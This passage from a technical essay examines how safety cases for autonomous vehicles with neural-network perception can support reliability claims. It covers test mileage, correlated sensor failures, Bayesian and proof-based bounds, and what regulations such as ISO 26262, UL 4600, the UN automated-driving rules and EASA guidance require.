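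The same mileage is far too small to support a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. At 30 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about nine million hours, which even with no failures supports only 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 330 times the target. In an earlier update, Waymo reported driving more than four million miles a week. At four million, the 90 billion miles needed for the target would take about 430 years. A fleet a hundred times larger could drive them in just over four years, but they would support the target only if there were no failures and no significant change to the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that changing even one line of code means driving the miles again.

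The record applies only to conditions like those in which Waymo drove. Its cities get no appreciable snow, so the record can't support claims about driving in snow. It also doesn't bound the perception error, because a car can misjudge its position many times without crashing. Few other developers can offer a record like this. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, wrote in December 2025 that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. US crash-reporting rules don't require companies to disclose their mileage.

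### Multiplying the failure rates of separate sensors

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to reach 10⁻⁹ with far less data by using three perception subsystems based on different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Each subsystem classifies the situation as dangerous or not, and the car follows the majority. It therefore misses a danger, or brakes for one that isn't there (a "ghost"), only if at least two subsystems make the same mistake.

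Let p be the highest probability, per hour, that any one subsystem makes a given kind of mistake. Assume that any two subsystems make the same kind of mistake together with probability at most c·p², where c = 1 covers full independence. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake, so

P(the combined system makes a mistake) ≤ 6·c·p²

With c = 1, a total of 10⁻⁹ allows each subsystem a p of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. By the rule of three, showing that a subsystem meets this limit takes about 230,000 failure-free hours, which agrees with the paper's figure of "order of 10⁵". Engineers can replay the same recordings after every software update, provided the car's own driving has little effect on what its sensors record.

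Fog shows how much depends on c. Suppose fog is present in 1% of hours and the subsystems make all their mistakes in it. To have an overall rate of p, each must fail at a rate of 100·p in fog. Even if their failures within the fog are independent, the chance that two fail together in a given hour is

1% × (100·p)² = 100·p²

So c is 100, and the bound rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷. Testing each subsystem separately wouldn't reveal this, because each still has an overall rate of p. A rarer shared cause would make c larger. If all the mistakes came from a condition present in one hour in 10,000, c would be 10,000. With no limit on c, the separate rates guarantee only that the total is at most 3·p, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is some 40,000 times the target.

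Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that fog affects the sensors in different ways. Cameras miss objects, lidar tends to report objects that aren't there, and radar works well in bad weather. The false lidar detections would also make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm. This argument is reasonable for fog, but it doesn't cover shared causes that nobody has thought of, and testing can't easily find them. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each of several programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, joint failures would occur around once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal one.

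Experiments with software give some reason to doubt that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably difficult and the others are more likely to fail too. They add that using diverse versions still improves reliability, though much less than it would if failures were independent. Sensors that respond to different physical signals are more plausibly independent than programs written to the same specification. But all three subsystems could still miss a mattress lying in the road if mattresses were missing from all their training data.

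### Starting from a belief about the system

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test record shows, and Bayesian methods let them use that knowledge. But a starting belief, or prior, chosen for convenience may determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this risk by using only one or two statements from an expert and assuming the worst case for everything else.

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who makes a single claim with a stated confidence. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. If the claim is false, the system could in the worst case fail on every use. The chance that the next use fails could therefore be slightly over 1%, about a thousand times the claimed rate. Without further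 evidence, supporting a failure probability of one in a billion would require the expert's doubt to be below one in a billion.

Clean testing helps because it soon exposes a system that often fails. Let θ be the expert's belief that the system never fails in the stated conditions. After n clean hours, the chance of a failure in the next hour is at most about

(1 − θ)/(θ·e·n)

where e is about 2.72. The worst case is a failure rate of about 1/n, since a much higher rate would probably have shown up in the test and a much lower one would add little risk. With θ at 90%, about 41 million clean hours bring the chance down to one in a billion. With θ at 99.9%, 370,000 are enough. (A system that fails far less than once in a billion hours would do almost as well as one that never fails.)

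The savings are large, but they depend on justifying θ. Littlewood and Strigini consider the argument that a development method can be trusted because it has always worked before. After k successes in k projects, an observer who started with no prior knowledge should expect the next project to succeed with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and reaching 99.9% takes 998. Each success would have to be a product that was actually ultra-reliable, and nobody could have confirmed that by testing.

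A high θ is hard to justify for a neural network. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a faultless network exists, and they point out that learned models lack the specifications that make ultra-high reliability possible for conventional systems. Once a tester finds a failure within the stated conditions, θ is zero and the formula gives no bound.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby proposed a way to combine a complex channel with a simple one that avoids assuming that the two fail independently. Channel A does the full job and fails at some small rate. Channel B does less, but is simple enough that engineers can argue it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its stated conditions. The system fails only if both channels fail. An imperfect B might fail every time A does, so the safe assumption is

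P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Hard inputs can make two imperfect channels fail together, so multiplying their failure rates could give a figure that is far too low. However, whether channel B is perfect doesn't depend on the input, even when a difficult image makes channel A more likely to fail.

For a car, A could be the perception network and B a simple monitor that can trigger a stop. About 300,000 failure-free hours would support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for A. If the probability that B is imperfect were one in 10,000, the product would be 10⁻⁹ per hour. One in 10,000 is far easier to argue for than one in a billion, but it is still a strong claim about a device that has to sense the road.

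The multiplication also requires the engineer's doubts about the two channels to be unrelated. If the evidence for both rests on the same description of the road, one mistake in that description could both make A less reliable than its tests suggest and make B imperfect. The scheme also works only if B can make the car safe by itself, and a monitor that stops the car on a motorway for no reason creates a new danger.

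Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a neural network can be perfect, which rules out using one as B, though not as A. A second estimator with a proved error bound is a better candidate for B, but confidence in its perfection depends on whether the proof's assumptions are true.

### The same limit for a worst-case proof

A worst-case proof covers only the images in its input-space model, and it doesn't show how often a real camera will produce an image outside the model. If any such image might cause a crash, a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires these images to appear in at most one hour in a billion. To establish this by comparing camera images with the model, an engineer would need three billion hours without a mismatch.

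Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about proofs of software. A proof may contain a mistake, though they expected better tools to reduce that problem greatly. The more fundamental difficulty is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. In other branches of engineering, a safety margin can cover such mismatches. A builder can make a beam stronger than the calculation requires, for example. Software often has no equivalent of a heavier load for a margin to cover. A wider error envelope protects against errors slightly larger than expected, but not against an image the model left out, on which the network's error could be any size.

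If the permitted conditions are restricted, part of the safety argument depends on the monitor that enforces the restriction. If dangerous glare occurs in one hour in a thousand, the monitor may miss at most one episode in a million. Showing this by testing requires three million episodes of glare without a miss.

A proof can still reduce the testing needed if it justifies a high θ. An engineer who is 99.9% sure that the proof is correct and its model complete needs about 370,000 clean hours, instead of the 41 million needed at 90%. How sure the engineer can be depends on what the model contains. An engineer can check a camera's geometry, but has no comparable way to check that a model includes everything that might dazzle, dirty or block the lens.

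## What each bound entitles a safety case to claim

A safety case has to put its conclusion into a sentence that an assessor can check. For the lane-keeping vehicle, the methods described so far support four different sentences:

- Worst-case claim: the vehicle never leaves its lane in any of the stated conditions, provided that the perception error stays within the envelope in all of them.
- Frame claim: with 99.9% confidence, at most 1% of images drawn like the samples have an error above the bound.
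- Run claim: a new run drawn like the calibration runs stays in the lane from start to finish with probability at least 99%.
- Interval claim: with 95% confidence, the probability that a run is safe lies between 99% and 99.8%.

The percentages are examples. The frame claim concerns only the camera, while the others concern the vehicle. The table shows the scope of each claim.

| | Worst-case claim | Frame claim | Run claim | Interval claim |
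|---|---|---|---|---|
| This particular drive | Applies while conditions stay on the list | Gives only a share of images | Gives only a share of runs | Gives only a share of runs |
| Rare conditions | Applies to those on the list | Allows every image in them to break the bound | Allows every run in them to fail | Allows every run in them to fail |
| An attacker | Applies if the attack stays within the stated conditions | Silent | Silent | Silent |
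| A new controller | Repeat the proof, keep the envelope | Collect new images if the vehicle goes to new places | Collect new runs | Repeat the calculation if the error rates carry over |
| A new network | Prove a new envelope | Test it on images held back from training | Collect new runs | Estimate new error rates |

### What would refute each claim

One observation can defeat the worst-case claim. If a test car records an error of 0.9 m under the listed conditions, and the envelope was 0.83 m, the claim's premise is false, even if the car stayed in its lane. If the car leaves its lane while every error is within 0.83 m, the fault is in the proof or in the model of the car's motion. On ice, for instance, the car may not respond to steering as the model predicts. Test teams therefore need to log perception errors as well as lane departures.

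A safety case that uses this claim must give a reason to believe the envelope holds, such as a checked model of what the camera can see. It also needs a monitor that detects when conditions fall outside the list, and an estimate of how often this happens.

The frame claim permits some violations, so refuting it requires a count of violations, not a single image. If exactly 1% of images violated the bound, 1,000 new images would contain about ten violations, and fewer than one such sample in a thousand would contain 22 or more. An engineer who counts 22 should conclude that the first sample had unusually few violations or that the new images come from different conditions.

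A safety case that uses the frame claim must show that the sampled images resemble those the vehicle will meet, and establish how a violation affects the vehicle. It must also account for retraining. Engineers can replay recorded images through a new version of the network, but each reuse weakens the evidence. Suppose they test 20 versions in turn on the same 688 images, stop at the first one with no violations, and learn only that each earlier version failed. The chance that they accept a version with a violation rate above 1% is then up to 2% instead of 0.1%, so the confidence falls to 98%. If they look at the images that caused the failures and retrain on them, the test no longer supports any particular confidence figure.

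An engineer can also refute the run claim, in this case by counting runs. The 99% is an average over calibration sets, so a modest excess of violations does not contradict the claim. With 1,000 calibration runs, the true violation rate for one bound typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points. An assessor who wants a claim that test results can contradict should ask for the version that holds for one calibration set with stated confidence.

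The strength of a per-run bound also depends on the length of the run. If a run lasts three seconds, an hour of driving contains 1,200 of them, and a 1% failure rate permits 12 lane departures an hour. The safety case therefore needs either a bound calibrated on whole trips or an argument for how short runs combine into long ones.

The interval claim is unusual because a very good record can refute it. If the probability of a safe run were at most 99.8%, the chance of 5,000 runs without a failure would be at most about one in 22,000. Such a record would show that the model misdescribes the system, perhaps by treating clustered errors as independent. That mistake can make a model too pessimistic, as it would here, or too optimistic, so the safety case needs evidence about how errors within a run depend on each other.

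### A worst-case proof with a fitted envelope

Many papers prove a worst-case theorem and then take its envelope from data. The claim that survives is statistical, for the following reason:

1. The theorem establishes that a run is safe whenever every error in it stays within the envelope.
2. An unsafe run must therefore contain at least one error outside the envelope, so P(unsafe run) ≤ P(some error in the run is outside the envelope).
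3. Data can limit the right-hand side but can't reduce it to zero. If the engineer checks the envelope on 688 fresh, independent runs and finds no error outside it, then with 99.9% confidence the right-hand side is at most 1%.
4. With 99.9% confidence, then, at least 99% of runs drawn like those 688 are safe.

The conclusion is a run claim with a confidence level.

Suppose the engineer instead checks 688 single images, each from a random moment in a different run. Step 3 then yields only a frame claim, that at most 1% of images fall outside the envelope. A run of 90 frames could have up to a 90% chance of containing such an image, so the theorem guarantees safety for only 10% of runs. Raising the guarantee to 99% of runs takes about 62,000 clean images, each from a different run. That is about as many images as 688 complete runs contain, but collecting them one per run takes 90 times as many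 runs.

In *VISION-SLS*, about five of the 500 test states fell outside the fitted envelope, so the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the fraction of such states outside it is 3.3% at 99.9% confidence. Over a 30-step path, the union bound on the chance that at least one state falls outside is 98%, which leaves almost no guarantee for a whole run.

A safety case can keep the worst-case claim only with an added assumption that rules out larger errors between the samples, such as a Lipschitz constant, and that assumption needs separate justification.

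### Reading average coverage as a promise for each situation

Suppose 2% of runs take place at dusk, facing a low sun. Half of those runs leave the lane, and no others do. The overall failure rate is 1%, which satisfies a claim that at least 99% of runs stay in the lane, but a passenger who sets out at dusk has a 50% chance of staying in the lane. Treating the 99% as that passenger's chance is a common overstatement.

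In general, if the overall failure rate is at most α and a group makes up a share w of all runs, the failure rate within the group can be as high as

α / w

or 100% if w is smaller than α. The claim therefore offers least protection in the rarest conditions, which are often the ones that worry engineers most.

Engineers can set a separate bound for any group they name in advance. Conformal prediction needs at least 99 runs from a group to set a 1% bound for it, so a bound for dusk would take about 5,000 ordinary runs, or 99 runs scheduled at dusk. Engineers can't do this for every conceivable group, because some are so narrow that they contain no samples.

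In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggests estimating the error on new data by adding a generalisation gap to the error on known data. The gap is the difference between performance on known and new data. If the error exceeds a bound on 0.2% of known images and the gap is at most 0.8 percentage points, the error exceeds that bound on at most 1% of new images. But EASA cautions that such errors are "quantities on average", so it suggests that applicants also find the parts of the operating conditions where errors are unusually high and mitigate the problem there.

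### Reading image conformance as system safety

A safety case also overstates its evidence if it treats the share of images that satisfy a bound as the probability that the vehicle is safe. A camera that makes one dangerous error in every 90-frame run satisfies the bound on 98.9% of images, yet with the original controller the vehicle leaves the lane in every run. The vehicle can also be safe when no image satisfies the bound. If the engineer sets the bound at 0.3 m and the camera is always wrong by 0.4 m, the vehicle never strays more than 0.48 m from the centre after its first step.

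The conformance figure can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show how large the violations are, how they are spread over runs, or how the controller responds. Bensalem and colleagues recommend analysing the whole system before its learned components, since studying the components alone may miss risks that come from their interaction with the rest of the system. EASA's procedure also requires the applicant to work out how later processing changes the network's failure probability. For example, a filter that averages several frames could remove an isolated error but pass on a long series of errors.

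EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research.

### Combining probabilities with conventional proofs

In conventional software verification, once an engineer has proved that a module always meets its specification, every other proof can assume it does. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organized by Rajeev Alur, describes probabilistic guarantees as difficult to integrate into this kind of reasoning. This is hardest in large systems that mix AI with traditional software, because learned components can make mistakes, even if only rarely. A proof that assumes an error of at most 0.83 m does not apply when the error is 0.9 m.

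The failure probabilities of separate components also add up. If a proof relies on 20 learned components and each meets its specification on 99% of runs, the union bound guarantees only that all 20 do so on at least 80% of runs. The true figure could be much higher, but proving that would require evidence about how often the components fail on the same runs.

The run-level bounds of Geng and colleagues partly solve this problem, because they make only one probabilistic statement, which covers the whole run. However, a change to another module can alter how the vehicle drives and so invalidate that statement. Engineers therefore can't reuse it as they would a proved specification.

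The workshop report describes worst-case guarantees as hard to obtain because verification tools do not scale well and engineers have to make assumptions about the environment. Participants also worried that exaggerating the worst case could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard whenever its error envelope allows for an obstacle might avoid every frontal collision but get hit from behind. A worst-case claim about one hazard can therefore be true of a vehicle that is dangerous in another way, and the safety case has to address both.

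### Road-vehicle standards

The road-vehicle standards require arguments and evidence but don't prescribe which of the four claims to make. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a network misreading glare. It directs developers to reduce the risk from both known and undiscovered hazardous scenarios. A worst-case claim can address the known scenarios, but undiscovered ones can't be listed in advance, so developers need exploratory testing and statistical evidence for them.

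ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles, including how to argue that a component meets its safety requirements. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should address without prescribing a method or a pass mark. It also uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer be true.

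*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 of driving automation, where the system performs the whole driving task. It proposes using UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to close the gap. ISO 5083, published as the technical specification *Road vehicles* (2025), has chapters on risk acceptance criteria, field monitoring and changes made during operation, and an annex on AI. Its worked examples include a quantitative acceptance criterion and validation by computing collision rates. A frame-level claim about perception error can't supply a collision rate unless someone also establishes how often perception errors lead to collisions.

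In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues criticized standards and guidelines for offering only high-level principles and leaving concrete methods to interpretation. ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 5083 are more specific about AI, but it is still largely up to the developer to choose the statistical claim and defend its assumptions.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They also need an audited safety management system, credible test environments (including simulators) and continuous monitoring after release. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but in CTV News' *First global rules adopted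 for self-driving cars*, a UN official gave the date as January 2027.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, while the accompanying Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China may adopt. Both apply from Level 3 upwards, so they don't cover a lane-keeping aid that a human driver supervises.

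A safety case is central to both instruments. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance figure. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) includes a session report that gives the binding instrument's number as 185 and describes the rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, also lists a valid safety case among the draft's requirements.

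"No unreasonable risk" is closer to the probabilistic view of safety than to the binary one because it allows some failures. A manufacturer doesn't have to prove that a perception error can never cause a crash. But a statistical claim has to be strong enough to support the comparison with a human driver, and a 99% claim about three-second runs isn't. A worst-case claim holds only for the conditions it covers. Regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios include all reasonably foreseeable conditions, so leaving out low sun would make the proof easier but weaken the safety case.

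In the guidance proposed for the regulation, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the "competent and careful human driver" is a general concept. Manufacturers may compare their system with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly, and neither approach is presumed better. They must explain their choice, and any data on human drivers must be suitably selected and interpreted. Two manufacturers could therefore submit quite different mixtures of proofs and statistics under the same rule.

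### EASA's guidance for aviation

EASA's 2024 guidance is more explicit and initially excludes machine-learning components that contain items at development assurance levels A or B, the two highest levels, which are used for functions whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. It cites limited operational experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet some of the most demanding objectives. This exclusion would probably cover a network that landed an airliner without a pilot or another system to catch its errors. A statistical claim about its images would not change that, especially since the evidence could hardly show failure rates as low as aviation requires.

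EASA's guidance is still developing. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a proposed third issue of the guidance, published in June, and proposed specifications from November 2025 that respond to the EU's AI Act. The third issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, according to EASA's announcement of a ten-week consultation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second regulatory proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

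Much of EASA's framework depends on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a component must work as intended. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, calls it a key part of the developer's argument because it also guides the selection of training data. A worst-case claim requires only a list of these conditions, while a statistical claim also requires knowing how often each occurs.

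EASA also expects monitoring to detect inputs from outside the domain, and considers this detection much harder for images than for simple sensor readings. During operation, the applicant must record data that can show whether the design assumptions still hold, including whether the distribution of inputs has shifted. The applicant must choose the metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods for this check before release.

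For a frame claim with a 1% ceiling, the threshold might be 22 violations in 1,000 images. If the true violation rate rose to 3%, the sample would reach the threshold about 95% of the time. If the rate rose only to 2%, the check would miss the change about two times in three, so detecting it reliably would take a larger sample or several evaluation periods. The images would also have to come from vehicles or aircraft with a second, more accurate position sensor.
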